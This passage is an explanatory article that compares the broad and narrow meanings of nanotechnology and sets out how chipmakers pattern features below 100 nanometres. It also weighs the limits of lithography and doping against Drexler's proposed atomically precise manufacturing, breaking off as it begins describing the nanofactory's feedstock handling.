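# Atomically precise manufacturing, chip fabrication and the future of computer hardware

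## What does the word nanotechnology cover?

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at very small sizes, usually from about 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms side by side. Researchers use the word for work in materials science, chemistry, medicine and electronics. In a much narrower sense, it means a proposed kind of manufacturing in which tiny machines would build large products by guiding reactive molecules to chosen places, so that every atom in the product has a specified position. Writers now mostly call this proposal atomically precise manufacturing (APM). Older texts call more or less the same idea "molecular manufacturing" or "molecular nanotechnology".

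Both meanings come up in discussions of the future of computers, so the claim that nanotechnology will keep computers improving can be read in two ways. If nanotechnology is defined by size, the claim is about an industry that already exists. The smallest parts of any advanced processor are well under 100 nanometres across, so every such chip is already a piece of nanotechnology. (The "2 nm" in the name of a manufacturing process is a marketing label and doesn't measure any of these parts.) If the word is used in the narrow sense, the claim is a forecast about machines that nobody has built. Evidence for or against one reading doesn't carry over to the other. Progress in chip fabrication doesn't show that molecular machinery would work, and chip factories would keep running even if the designs for molecular machinery had a fatal flaw.

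The claim usually relies on Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Transistors are the electrical switches that make up a chip's logic circuits. People often use the law to describe computation per dollar, but that depends on much more than the transistor count. For decades, engineers kept doubling the count largely by making transistors smaller, but the size of atoms limits how small they can get. This limit explains the interest in APM, which some writers expect to take over when chip fabrication, the industrial process that makes today's integrated circuits, can't shrink its parts any further.

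### How small is small?

Atoms are between 0.1 and 0.5 nanometres wide and a strand of DNA is about 2.5 nanometres wide, according to the International Institute for Nanotechnology at Northwestern University. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick, according to the University of Rochester's *What is Nanotechnology?*. A silicon atom, the most important atom for chips, is a little over 0.2 nanometres wide, so a line 100 nanometres wide is about 450 silicon atoms across.

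Two "nanoscale" objects can differ a millionfold in volume. Crystalline silicon has about 50 atoms per cubic nanometre, so a cube 1 nanometre on a side holds about 50 atoms and a cube 100 nanometres on a side holds about 50 million. A manufacturer can misplace a few thousand atoms in the larger cube and the part will very likely still work, but a single missing atom is 2% of the smaller one. Calling both cubes "nanoscale" therefore leaves open how much control anyone has over individual atoms.

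### Where the word came from

The narrow idea is older than the word. In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman said that the principles of physics, as far as he could see, "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom". The quotation is from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes atomically precise technology and credits Feynman as the first scientist to suggest building devices to atomic specifications.

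The word "nanotechnology" came from precision engineering. Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science coined it at a production-engineering conference in 1974. *The 50th Anniversary of Nanotechnology* recounts that he had looked at how the accuracy of machining had improved and predicted that industry would need accuracy of about one nanometre in the twenty-first century. His 1974 paper, as quoted by the International Institute for Nanotechnology, described nanotechnology as "production technology to get the extra high accuracy and ultrafine dimensions", which is a good description of what chipmakers went on to do. But another sentence of Taniguchi's, reproduced by the Foresight Institute, has engineers separating, consolidating and deforming materials "by one atom or one molecule". The word was therefore ambiguous from the start, because Taniguchi used it for a trend towards ever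 finer cutting and coating that he could see was heading towards the single atom.

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made the word famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he applied it to Feynman's idea. (He did not know that Taniguchi had already used it, according to Encyclopedia.pub, a tertiary source that deserves little weight.) The book described "assemblers", very small machines that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. Drexler followed it in 1992 with *Nanosystems*, a technical work. *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), a set of notes by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), records that he had different aims for the two books. In *Engines of Creation* he tried to estimate the outer boundary of what might one day be possible, and he accepted a looser standard of proof. In *Nanosystems* he argued for a smaller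 range of machines, materials and products, and tried to show that they were feasible in principle.

An objection to the assemblers of 1986 may not apply to the factories of 1992. The chemist Richard Smalley, the best-known critic, argued against a machine that could make anything. Drexler answers that he never proposed one, although he did use the phrase "universal assembler" in a section heading.

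### How the broad meaning won

Around 2000 the US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) to coordinate nanotechnology research across federal agencies. Its founding definition, which the National Institutes of Health republished from a White House budget document for fiscal year 2001, covers "research and technology development at the atomic, molecular, or macromolecular levels", at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres. The resulting structures must have new properties "because of their small to intermediate size", but the definition does not require them to be built by placing individual atoms.

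The officials had a sensible reason for choosing such a broad definition. According to an archived page of *FAQs* on the Initiative, research managers had noticed that physicists, biologists, chemists, materials scientists and several kinds of engineer were all working on "interlocking issues at the nanoscale", often without the benefit of each other's insights. A common programme could bring them together, but a definition confined to molecular machinery would have excluded most of them. The journal *Nanotechnology* used a similarly broad definition, quoted by UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development organisation. It covered both the "top-down" sculpting of small parts out of larger pieces and the "bottom-up" building of structures from molecules or atoms.

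The American statute of 2003 that put the programme on a legal footing, now the US Code's *15 U.S.C. § 7509* (2019), sets no size range. It defines nanotechnology as the science and technology that will let people "understand, measure, manipulate, and manufacture at the atomic, molecular, and supramolecular levels". (Supramolecular structures are assemblies of several molecules.) Its stated aim is products with "fundamentally new molecular organization", which suits supporters of APM very well. The Initiative nevertheless settled on a working definition based on size. Foresight Institute's *A better nanotechnology definition* criticised this shorter version, saying that the older wording had been confusing but officials had at least been trying to get beyond "anything 1-100 nm", and now they had "given up".

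In 2015, Open Philanthropy noted Drexler's complaint that "nanotechnology" has come to refer to "substantially unrelated areas of materials science and nanoscale device fabrication". This is hard to dispute as a description of current usage, but it is a weaker argument for restoring Drexler's meaning, since Taniguchi used the word first and meant something much closer to chipmaking. There is also a reasonable case for the broad definition, because materials do behave differently at the nanoscale and the people who study that behaviour share problems. But the fact that a project fits the broad definition doesn't show whether it brings molecular manufacturing closer.

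### The official definitions

The definitions of nanotechnology that officials and companies now cite most come from three bodies. These bodies disagree about what the word covers, including whether it covers computer chips.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About Nanotechnology* defines nanotechnology as "the understanding and control of matter at the nanoscale", approximately 1 to 100 nanometres, where "unique phenomena enable novel applications". The Initiative stresses that nanotechnology is more than working at ever smaller dimensions. This condition gives little reason to exclude a transistor that is merely smaller than last year's, partly because electrons behave differently in very small transistors (they leak through barriers that would stop them in larger ones), and partly because the Initiative lists information technology first among the industries that nanotechnology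 is improving.

*Nanotechnologies* (2023), the vocabulary standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines nanotechnology as the "application of scientific knowledge to manipulate and control matter predominantly in the nanoscale". The purpose must be to use properties that depend on size and structure, and that differ both from those of individual atoms or molecules and from what larger pieces of the same material would lead one to expect. ISO starts its nanoscale at about 1 nanometre because, without a lower limit, single atoms, small groups of atoms and individual molecules could all count as "nano-objects". It makes a few exceptions for things too useful to leave out, such as graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. A "nanomaterial" may be a large object if it has internal or surface structure in the nanoscale. This seems to include the patterned silicon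 of a chip, though ISO cautions that an article containing nanomaterials isn't necessarily one itself.

The European Commission has the narrower aim of defining "nanomaterial", not "nanotechnology", so that regulators know when extra safety rules apply. The current definition, from 2022, covers a "natural, incidental or manufactured material consisting of solid particles", as summarised in the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Nanomaterials*. At least half of the particles, by number, have to fall in the size range. That threshold is a convention, and the Commission's staff found no scientific rationale for any other figure, according to the European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022). The definition also excludes single molecules. A recital of the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022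 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) excludes large solid products, even those with an internal structure at the nanoscale. The business site EUbusiness carries what appears to be the Commission's own explanation of that exclusion, which gives computer chips as the example.

Welding fumes, which the Commission's staff give as an example of an accidental nanomaterial, fit the European definition if enough of their particles are small enough. The definition excludes computer processors, though they contain the most intricate nanoscale structures that industry makes. This distinction is reasonable because people inhale fumes, but it shows that an official definition of "nano" has little to do with skill at arranging atoms.

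Even the size range used to define nanotechnology has varied. A 2005 European briefing, reprinted as Times Higher Education's *Questions and answers on risk assessment of nanotechnology products* (2005), put it at 0.2 to 100 nanometres, which is low enough to include a single atom.

### What APM means

Drexler defines nanotechnology by its method, and the small size follows from that. Open Philanthropy's notes describe APM as a proposed technology that would turn simple, cheap molecules, made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, into a very wide range of products with atomic precision. Arrays of nanoscale devices would build the products by guiding the motion of reactive molecules. A data file would specify each product, as it does for a 3D printer. The complete system, a desktop-sized or larger machine containing huge numbers of these devices, is called a "nanofactory".

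The central chemical step in the proposal is mechanosynthesis, which means forming or breaking chemical bonds at a chosen site by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. In ordinary chemistry, molecules move around in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide in the right way. Chemists steer the outcome by choosing conditions such as the ingredients and the temperature. In mechanosynthesis, a device would hold a reactive molecule against a particular spot on a workpiece, and the position would determine where the bond forms. Drexler calls the common description of this as building "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation, as Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reports. He points out that chemists routinely get atomically precise results without manipulating individual atoms.

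APM is different from atomically precise *fabrication*, which scientists can already do in the laboratory. Fabrication means placing or removing individual atoms or molecules at chosen sites, in tiny quantities. In a well-known example, IBM researchers spelled out their company's initials in single atoms on a surface. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses a surface with an extremely sharp tip and can also push atoms around with it.

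Some of Drexler's 1992 targets, which Open Philanthropy lists, give a way to estimate how far the IBM letters are from manufacturing. They include more than a million mechanosynthetic operations per second for each device, and the assembly of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. Assuming each operation adds one atom, a single device at a million operations a second would need 5 × 10^19 seconds, or about 1.6 trillion years, to make the kilogram. To finish in 10,000 seconds, a nanofactory would need about 5 × 10^15 such devices working at once. Placing an atom exactly is an achievement, but most of the gap between the IBM letters and a nanofactory is in the number of devices needed and in their speed, which no microscope tip comes near.

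The official definitions handle all this rather badly. Suppose somebody built a nanofactory and used it to make a flawless diamond rod a metre long. The rod would not be a nanomaterial under the European definition, because it is a large solid product. It would probably not be one under ISO's definition either, because ISO warns against classing a material as nanostructured based on its crystal structure alone, and a perfect crystal has no other structure that could qualify. The machine's inner workings would be nanotechnology by anyone's definition, but the rod might not be.

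### Size, precision and production

People use the word "nanotechnology" without distinguishing three properties that can occur separately. The first is small size, officially roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. The second is atomic precision, which means every atom has a specified place. The third is programmable high-volume production, which means the maker can change the design by changing the instructions and can make the product in bulk. APM requires all three. The comparison below checks five examples for each property.

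| Example | Small size | Atomic precision | Programmable high-volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip | Yes, in its parts | No | Yes, for patterns on a wafer |
| Nanoparticle | Yes | Usually not | High volume, but not programmable |
| Protein | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only for chains of amino acids |
| Atom placed by a microscope | Below the usual range | Yes | Programmable, but a few atoms at a time |
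| Nanofactory (proposed) | Yes, in its working parts | Yes | Yes |

Chip fabrication can do more than APM advocates sometimes acknowledge. A chip factory works from a design file, makes billions of transistors at once and can make a different pattern the next month. But it cannot control individual atoms. The lines it makes have slightly ragged edges, and the impurity atoms that engineers add to silicon to adjust its conductivity are scattered more or less at random.

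Nanoparticles are hard to make uniform. An ordinary batch contains a range of sizes, which is why the Commission had to base its definition on a size distribution and a 50% threshold. Some very small particles are exceptions. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, describe metal clusters with an exact number of atoms, which chemists make by carefully controlling reaction time and temperature. However, chemists have to find a different recipe for each type of cluster.

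Proteins come closest, because each copy of a protein has the same atoms bonded in the same order. The ribosome, the part of the cell that builds proteins, links amino acids in the order set by a strand of RNA. Biologists can change the gene to get a different protein, in industrial quantities if needed. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler lists the basic operations that APM needs (binding reactive molecules, positioning them, directing reactions to specific sites, and doing so in programmed sequences) and notes that ribosomes already do all of these, though in a context very different from a factory's. But a ribosome only makes chains from a small set of building blocks, and each chain then has to fold itself up in water. It can't make a diamond gear or a copper wire. So proteins show that programmable, atomically precise production is physically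 possible for one class of soft material, but leave open whether machines could do the same for hard materials.

The microscope fails only on volume. The nanofactory passes on every count, and is the only entry in the table that doesn't exist.

### "Atomic-scale manufacturing" in 2026

More exact-sounding terms no longer reliably avoid the confusion, because companies and researchers have begun to stretch them too. In 2026 ATLANT 3D launched a machine called the Nanofabricator Pro. The company has used the phrases "atomic-scale manufacturing" and "atomic-layer additive manufacturing" for its approach, according to the trade-press article *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI*. A reader who saw only those phrases might well think that an early nanofactory had gone on sale.

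The machine deposits extremely thin layers of material where a researcher wants them, which is useful and similar to methods chipmakers already use. The "atomic" in the name refers to the thinness of the layers. Software controls where each patch of material goes on the surface, but not where each atom sits within the patch. The product is therefore programmable and works at a small scale in at least one direction, but it lacks atomic precision in the sense that APM requires. The article describes it as a research tool for trying out new materials, not for mass-producing chips.

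The term "APM" is also being broadened, though in this case with an argument. Shvydun and colleagues include folded DNA structures, layer-by-layer deposition and metal clusters in their survey of "the current state of APM". They object that earlier writers focused on a single extreme version of the technology and ignored the intermediate steps, where progress has been made and which they think will make any later version possible. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, counts folded DNA and scanning tunnelling microscopes as nanotechnology but not as APM, because neither allows "programmable manufacturing of macroscopic structures".

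Shvydun and colleagues are right that a field needs to look at its intermediate steps, but giving those steps the same name as the end goal makes it very hard to say how far away the goal is. Someone asking about the future of computers mostly wants to know that distance. The narrower usage is therefore better here, with "atomically precise fabrication" as the term for the laboratory work.

The loose use of "nanotechnology" misleads most easily on funding. Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology research between fiscal years 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). That money was for work on everything in the size range, in fields from medicine and energy to food safety, and not specifically for the technology Drexler described. When Open Philanthropy looked into APM in 2015, it found a few small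 non-profits working on the subject explicitly and little explicit attention from academics, although related fields such as DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy were active. The $20.9 billion is therefore no evidence that governments thought APM promising, and the lack of a nanofactory doesn't show a poor return on the money, since hardly anyone was spending it on trying to build one.

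## How do factories make chips with features below 100 nanometres?

Factories make chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. They coat the wafer with a thin film, print a pattern on the film with light, and use the printed film as a stencil for chemicals that add or remove material. After dozens of such layers, each chip on the wafer contains billions of transistors and the wires between them. The method is so productive because light prints a huge number of shapes at once. But it acts on whole regions of material, and where each atom ends up within a region depends on chemistry and chance, so the chips lack atomic precision.

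### One layer, step by step

In a chip's lowest wiring layers, narrow metal lines connect neighbouring transistors. To make one of these layers, a factory starts with a wafer that already has its transistors, covered by a flat layer of insulator. A machine drips liquid resist, a light-sensitive material, onto the wafer, then spins the wafer to spread the resist into an even film a few tens of nanometres thick.

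The wafer then goes into a scanner, which prints the pattern in a process called lithography. For the finest layers, the scanner uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on EUV scanners. A laser hits droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and the scanner focuses it with mirrors instead of lenses. The light bounces off a mask, a patterned mirror that carries an enlarged picture of the layer, and the other mirrors project a reduced image onto the resist. The scanner prints one rectangle, moves the wafer and prints the next one.

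With older ultraviolet light, each photon (a packet of light) directly drives a chemical reaction in the resist. An EUV photon carries about 92 electronvolts, far more than it takes to break a chemical bond. As *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) describes, the photon first knocks an electron out of an atom, and a shower of slower electrons follows within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). These slower electrons cause most of the chemical reactions. They travel a few nanometres before they stop, so the chemical pattern in the resist is blurrier than the light pattern. In the most common type of resist, the electrons release acid, and when the factory bakes the wafer, each acid molecule makes a small patch of the surrounding resist soluble.

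A liquid developer now washes away the exposed resist, leaving open trenches. In the next step, etching, ions from a reactive plasma strike the wafer almost vertically and cut into the insulator wherever the resist doesn't cover it. The factory then strips off the remaining resist, deposits metal over everything, and polishes the surface until metal remains only in the trenches, where it forms the wires.

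Transistors, unlike wires, need doping, the addition of impurity atoms such as phosphorus or boron. The resist can act as a stencil here too. A machine fires impurity ions at the wafer, the resist stops those that hit it, and the rest lodge in the silicon. Heating then repairs the damaged crystal and lets the impurities settle into it. Engineers can control the number of ions per square centimetre and, by setting the ions' energy, their average depth, but not where any particular ion ends up.

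Factories inspect chips throughout production. Optical instruments check whether each new layer lines up with the one below, electron microscopes measure line widths at sample points, and other machines look for defects. HotHardware's *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool* gives a quoted alignment accuracy of 0.7 nanometres for ASML's newest production scanner, about the width of three silicon atoms. This figure describes how well one whole pattern lines up with another, and a single edge within the pattern can be further off. Factories can't examine every transistor after every step, so they rely on electrical tests to find the chips that don't work.

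### What limits the size of a printed line?

Engineers measure a pattern of parallel lines by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. Half of this, the half-pitch, is the width of each line if the lines and gaps are equally wide. The smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure is

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. Finely spaced lines on the mask scatter light at wide angles, and if the mirrors don't collect that light, the lines don't appear in the image. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the resist, the angle of the illumination and corrections to the mask. Engineers have spent decades lowering k1, but it can't go below 0.25 for regular lines in a single exposure.

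ASML's standard EUV scanners have an aperture of 0.33, so with a fairly demanding k1 of 0.3 the formula gives 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nanometres. Its newer "High NA" scanners have an aperture of 0.55, which reduces the result to about 7 nanometres.

The wider aperture reduces the depth over which the image stays sharp from about 124 nanometres to about 45, so the wafer has to be flatter and the resist thinner. These estimates divide the wavelength by the square of the aperture and set a second process factor to 1, as *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) does. The paper argues for a simpler projector that has a lower aperture and gets more light to the wafer, with repeated patterning to make the narrow lines.

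Repeated patterning works because the formula limits a single exposure, not the finished chip. A factory can print every second line, then shift the pattern and print the lines in between. It can also print a line, coat its sides with a thin film and remove the original line, which leaves two narrower ones. Chipmakers used such methods for years with the previous generation of scanners, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and, with water between the lens and the wafer, have an aperture of 1.35. At a k1 of 0.3, the smallest half-pitch those scanners can print in one exposure is about 43 nanometres. Every extra pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

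### Why "2 nm" isn't a measurement

In the industry's early decades, the number in the name of a manufacturing process was roughly the length of a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off. The numbers later shrank faster than the gates and so became marketing labels.

Intel, for example, has published the dimensions of its 18A process, which is in high-volume production in 2026. The name stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres. The gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next, is 50 nanometres, according to Intel (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025) reports from Intel's conference paper that the tightest metal pitch, the spacing of the finest wires, is 32 nanometres, about 18 times the length in the name. A standard 18A memory cell, which normally has six transistors, covers 0.021 square micrometres, so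 each transistor takes up about as much room as a square 59 nanometres on a side.

Intel's 18A process has the same gate pitch as its predecessors, Intel 4 and Intel 3, at 50 nanometres. Its finest wires are slightly further apart than theirs, which have a pitch of 30 nanometres. Yet 18A fits about 30% more circuitry into the same area than Intel 3, because the standard blocks from which designers build circuits are shorter. The densest blocks shrank from 210 nanometres tall to 160, which accounts for the whole gain (210/160 ≈ 1.31). Much of this reduction came from moving the power wires to the back of the chip, where they no longer compete with the signal wires for space.

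Metal pitch is no better for ranking processes. The third-generation "7 nm" process from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has a smaller metal pitch than 18A, according to Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, but its transistor density is much lower. SMIC makes these chips without EUV. Printing even a 32-nanometre pitch in a single exposure with 193-nanometre light would need a k1 of about 0.11, far below the minimum of 0.25, so SMIC has to make its finest patterns in several passes.

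The Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began mass-producing chips with its 2 nm process in the last quarter of 2025, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Jones (2025) complained in *IEDM 2025* that TSMC's conference paper on the process gave no pitches or memory cell size.

### Where High NA stands in 2026

High NA scanners have only just entered production. In July 2026, Intel became the first company to ship a high-volume logic product made with them, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). The scanners print only certain layers of some of the processors code-named Panther Lake. Intel has also qualified those layers on standard EUV scanners, and ASML says that the yields match, so the chips don't depend on High NA. This fits the dimensions above,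 because a standard EUV scanner can print a 32-nanometre pitch (a half-pitch of 16 nanometres) in one pass.

By September, High NA scanners had processed more than a million wafers (ASML, 2026), but that count includes tests and research as well as products. With today's masks, they print a smaller area per exposure than earlier EUV scanners. Designers of very large chips must either fit the design into that area or stitch two exposures together. Intel and ASML are promoting larger masks as the longer-term solution.

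Huang (2026) reports in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that ten High NA EUV systems were running at four customers in September, with three more on the way. Huang thinks adoption now depends less on the optics than on whether chipmakers can justify the cost. TSMC seems to be in no hurry, as it plans to start using High NA in production in 2030, according to CNA's *ASML, Zeiss say next-generation chipmaking technology may be ready in 10 years*.

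### Too few photons

Sharper optics don't solve the problem that EUV light delivers rather few photons. Suppose a scanner delivers a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. A square centimetre contains 10^14 square nanometres, so each square nanometre receives 3 × 10^-16 joules. One EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts, or about 1.47 × 10^-17 joules, so each square nanometre receives about 20 photons.

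Photons arrive independently, so the number that lands on a given spot follows a Poisson distribution, and its typical deviation from the average is the square root of the average. For an average of 20 photons, that is about 4.5, or 22%. Two neighbouring square nanometres that should get identical doses will often differ by a quarter or more. Engineers call this variation shot noise. It was a much smaller problem with the older 193-nanometre light, because each of those photons has about a fourteenth of the energy, so the same dose contains about 14 times as many.

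The noise averages out over larger areas, but a chip has so many parts that rare events matter. If the resist absorbs a fifth of the light, the area of a square contact hole 16 nanometres on a side absorbs about 1,000 photons, with a typical deviation of 3%. On a chip with 10 billion such holes, a handful would absorb nearly 20% less light than they should. If the process can't tolerate that, those holes may not open.

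Randomness comes from the resist as well as the light. *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) points out that the active ingredients of an ordinary resist lie at random positions in the film, which adds to the shot noise. According to the paper, the randomness occasionally stops a feature from printing at all, and it makes printed edges deviate from a straight line (line-edge roughness).

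*Lithographic performance of ZEP520A and mr-PosEBR resists* reported in 2017 that the smoother of two laboratory resists had a roughness of about 1.5 nanometres after EUV exposure. This is one standard deviation, so the edge was often further than that from its average position. If both edges of a 16-nanometre line varied this much independently, the line's width would typically vary by about 2.1 nanometres, or 13%. Production lines should do better now, partly because etching smooths away some of the roughness. Still, 1.5 nanometres is about the width of seven silicon atoms. The roughness is partly due to the large size of resist molecules. An older resist with very long chain molecules had a roughness of more than 6 nanometres.

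More light would reduce the relative noise, but halving it takes four times the dose, which means longer exposures and fewer wafers per hour. Resist designers call this the trade-off between resolution, roughness and sensitivity. High NA eases it a little because the image has more contrast, which Intel says reduces the light needed for each exposure. Chemists are also trying resists whose chain molecules all have the same sequence of units, as copies of a protein do. This removes one source of randomness, but the molecules still settle into the film in a disorderly way, and the photons still arrive at random.

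### One impurity atom, more or less

The same arithmetic applies to doping. In a modern transistor, current flows through thin sheets of silicon, and the part of each sheet under the gate is called the channel. A channel 5 nanometres thick, 15 wide and 15 long has a volume of 1,125 cubic nanometres. At 50 atoms per cubic nanometre, it contains about 56,000 silicon atoms.

Doping the channel at 10^18 atoms per cubic centimetre would be moderate by the standards of older transistors. A cubic centimetre is 10^21 cubic nanometres, so there would be one dopant atom per 1,000 cubic nanometres, or an average of 1.1 per channel. If the dopants land at random, about 32% of channels will have none, 37% will have one, 21% will have two and 10% will have three or more. Even two channels with one dopant each can behave differently, because an impurity in the middle of the channel affects the current differently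 from one near the end. The threshold voltage, at which a transistor switches on, therefore varies between transistors of the same design on the same wafer.

Engineers have mostly responded by depending less on dopants in the channel. Intel's 18A process offers eight threshold voltages, which Intel sets by adjusting the gate materials. According to Tom's Hardware, these transistors have little room for the traditional method of adjusting the doping. This change removes much of the problem in the channel, but the regions at either end still need heavy doping, and the grain of the gate materials also varies randomly.

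*Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to place dopants one at a time. Researchers can fire single ions into silicon and routinely place them to within 100 nanometres, but an accuracy of about 15 nanometres, the length of the entire channel in the example, is still a challenge. The only method that can put a dopant in silicon with atomic precision uses the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, and its slowness is one of the main obstacles to using it for anything large.

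### How circuits put up with variation

Chips work anyway because designers assume that no two transistors will be the same. Digital logic also tolerates small voltage errors. Each logic gate puts out a fresh high or low voltage instead of passing on the exact voltage it receives, so small errors die out rather than build up along a chain of gates.

Designers also simulate each circuit with transistors at the extremes the factory expects to produce, for example with one type unusually fast and the other unusually slow. They call these extremes "skew corners", and the chip has to work at all of them. The margins make the chip slower and increase its energy use, because a circuit that must work with slow transistors can't take full advantage of average ones. A technology brief from Intel (2026) reports that 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, has 33% tighter skew corners. The new version gives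 9% more performance at the same power and about the same density. Intel also changed the contacts and added new types of transistor, so the brief doesn't show how much of the gain came from less variation.

Margins can't absorb every fault, so manufacturers add spare rows to memory arrays, switch off broken processor cores, sell slower chips at lower prices and throw the rest away. Even so, very few transistors fail. Jones reports that, in TSMC's 2 nm process, more than 80% of 256-megabit test memories worked on average. With six transistors per bit, each memory has about 1.6 billion transistors. If fatal defects occur at random and TSMC didn't repair any of the memories with spare cells, an 80% yield means about one fatal defect per 7 billion transistors. Chipmakers can therefore make extremely reliable products from parts that all differ at the atomic scale. For APM, this means that a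 rough edge or a stray dopant is only worth removing if the improvement is bigger than the cost of tolerating it.

### Control to a single layer of atoms

Chipmakers can already control one dimension, the thickness of a film, to about the size of an atom. They use atomic layer deposition, which builds the film through chemical reactions that stop by themselves. To make aluminium oxide, for example, a machine lets in a gas of aluminium-containing molecules, which react with the surface until they have used up the available sites. The molecules don't react with each other, so any extra gas stays loose and the machine pumps it out. Water vapour then reacts with the attached molecules, adding oxygen and creating new sites for the next round. Each cycle adds about a tenth of a nanometre, so twenty cycles make a film about 2 nanometres thick. The film is almost equally thick on the top, sides and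 bottom of a deep trench. Chipmakers need this evenness for the insulator that wraps all the way around the channels of the newest transistors.

Atomic layer etching does the reverse. To etch silicon, a machine can expose it to chlorine, which reacts with the top layer of atoms and weakens their bonds to the layer below. The machine then bombards the surface with argon ions that have enough energy to knock off the weakened layer but not the silicon underneath. When the chlorinated layer is gone, the etching more or less stops.

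Thickness control is especially valuable in transistors built from stacked sheets. As Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro brings 2nm process technology to phones* explains, the factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium to free the silicon sheets, and forms the insulator and metal gate around them. The crystal's growth time therefore sets the thickness of the channel, and it is much easier to control than the width of a printed line. Film thickness can also set a width, as when a factory coats the sides of a printed line and keeps only the coating.

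But neither process controls where any individual atom goes. Molecules in the gas attach to whatever free sites they reach, and because they are bulky they block some of the neighbouring sites, so one cycle usually adds less than a complete layer. Many of the resulting films are amorphous, which means that their atoms have no regular arrangement. Nearly all the atoms in the silicon itself do sit in exact, repeating positions, because crystals grow that way without chipmakers having to place each atom. Chipmakers still can't specify exactly where the crystal ends or which of its sites hold an impurity.

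### Chip fabrication and APM compared

Mechanosynthesis would need at least one controlled motion for every molecule it adds, whereas light can pattern many features at once. At its quoted rate of 175 wafers an hour, one High NA scanner covers about 3.4 × 10^15 square nanometres a second, or 13 trillion squares 16 nanometres on a side. A device that met Drexler's target of a million operations a second would take five months to perform that many operations. The scanner places no atoms, though, and the wafer still has to go through all the other steps. The APM column below lists the proposal's aims, not measurements.

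| | Chip fabrication | APM (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| How position is set | Light projects a pattern, and chemicals act wherever the resist is open | A device holds a reactive molecule against a chosen site |
| Precision across the surface | Finest lines about 16 nm wide in Intel's 18A; edges uneven by several atoms; newest scanner aligns layers to about 0.7 nm | Every atom in its specified place |
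| Precision in thickness | About one atomic layer for the best films and etches | Every atom in its specified place |
| Errors | Random edges, dopants and missing features; design margins, spare parts and testing deal with them | Very few intended; the rate in a working system is unknown |
| Materials | Crystalline silicon with many metals, oxides and other films | Mainly solids made from common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon |
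| Output | Billions of transistors per chip; up to about 175 wafers an hour through one scanner | Target of a one-kilogram product in under 10,000 seconds |
| Maturity | Mass production | No working system |

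## How would atomically precise manufacturing work?

The most detailed design for APM is in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which he developed from his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). In this design, small organic molecules enter a factory in solution and a solid product comes out. Machines inside the factory sort the molecules, attach them to tools, press each tool against a workpiece until a bond forms, and join the resulting small parts into larger ones. Nobody has built any of the main machines, so the case for the design rests on calculation.

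### From feedstock to finished product

The factory would first sort the molecules in its feedstock. Drexler proposes rotors set into the factory wall, with pockets around the rim that each bind one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up a molecule from the liquid outside, the rotor turns, and the molecule is released inside. Pockets will sometimes pick up the wrong molecule, so the feedstock passes through several rotors in a row. If each rotor let through one contaminant in a thousand, five would cut contamination by a factor of 10^15. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Drexler's cascades would leave less than one contaminant in 10^15 molecules. A device one micrometre across could tolerate one in 10^10, because it only has room for about 10^10 small molecules.

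Next, each molecule has to be attached to a tool. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) works through this step for acetylene, a molecule of two carbon and two hydrogen atoms. The acetylene enters a carbon tube 0.7 nanometres wide, which sits in a sliding diamond drawer. The drawer carries the molecule through the wall, a thin rod pushes it into a chamber, and a pair of silicon atoms on the tool, which have unpaired electrons, bonds to it. Freitas and Merkle admit that the silicon tool needs more modelling before anyone can be sure it works.

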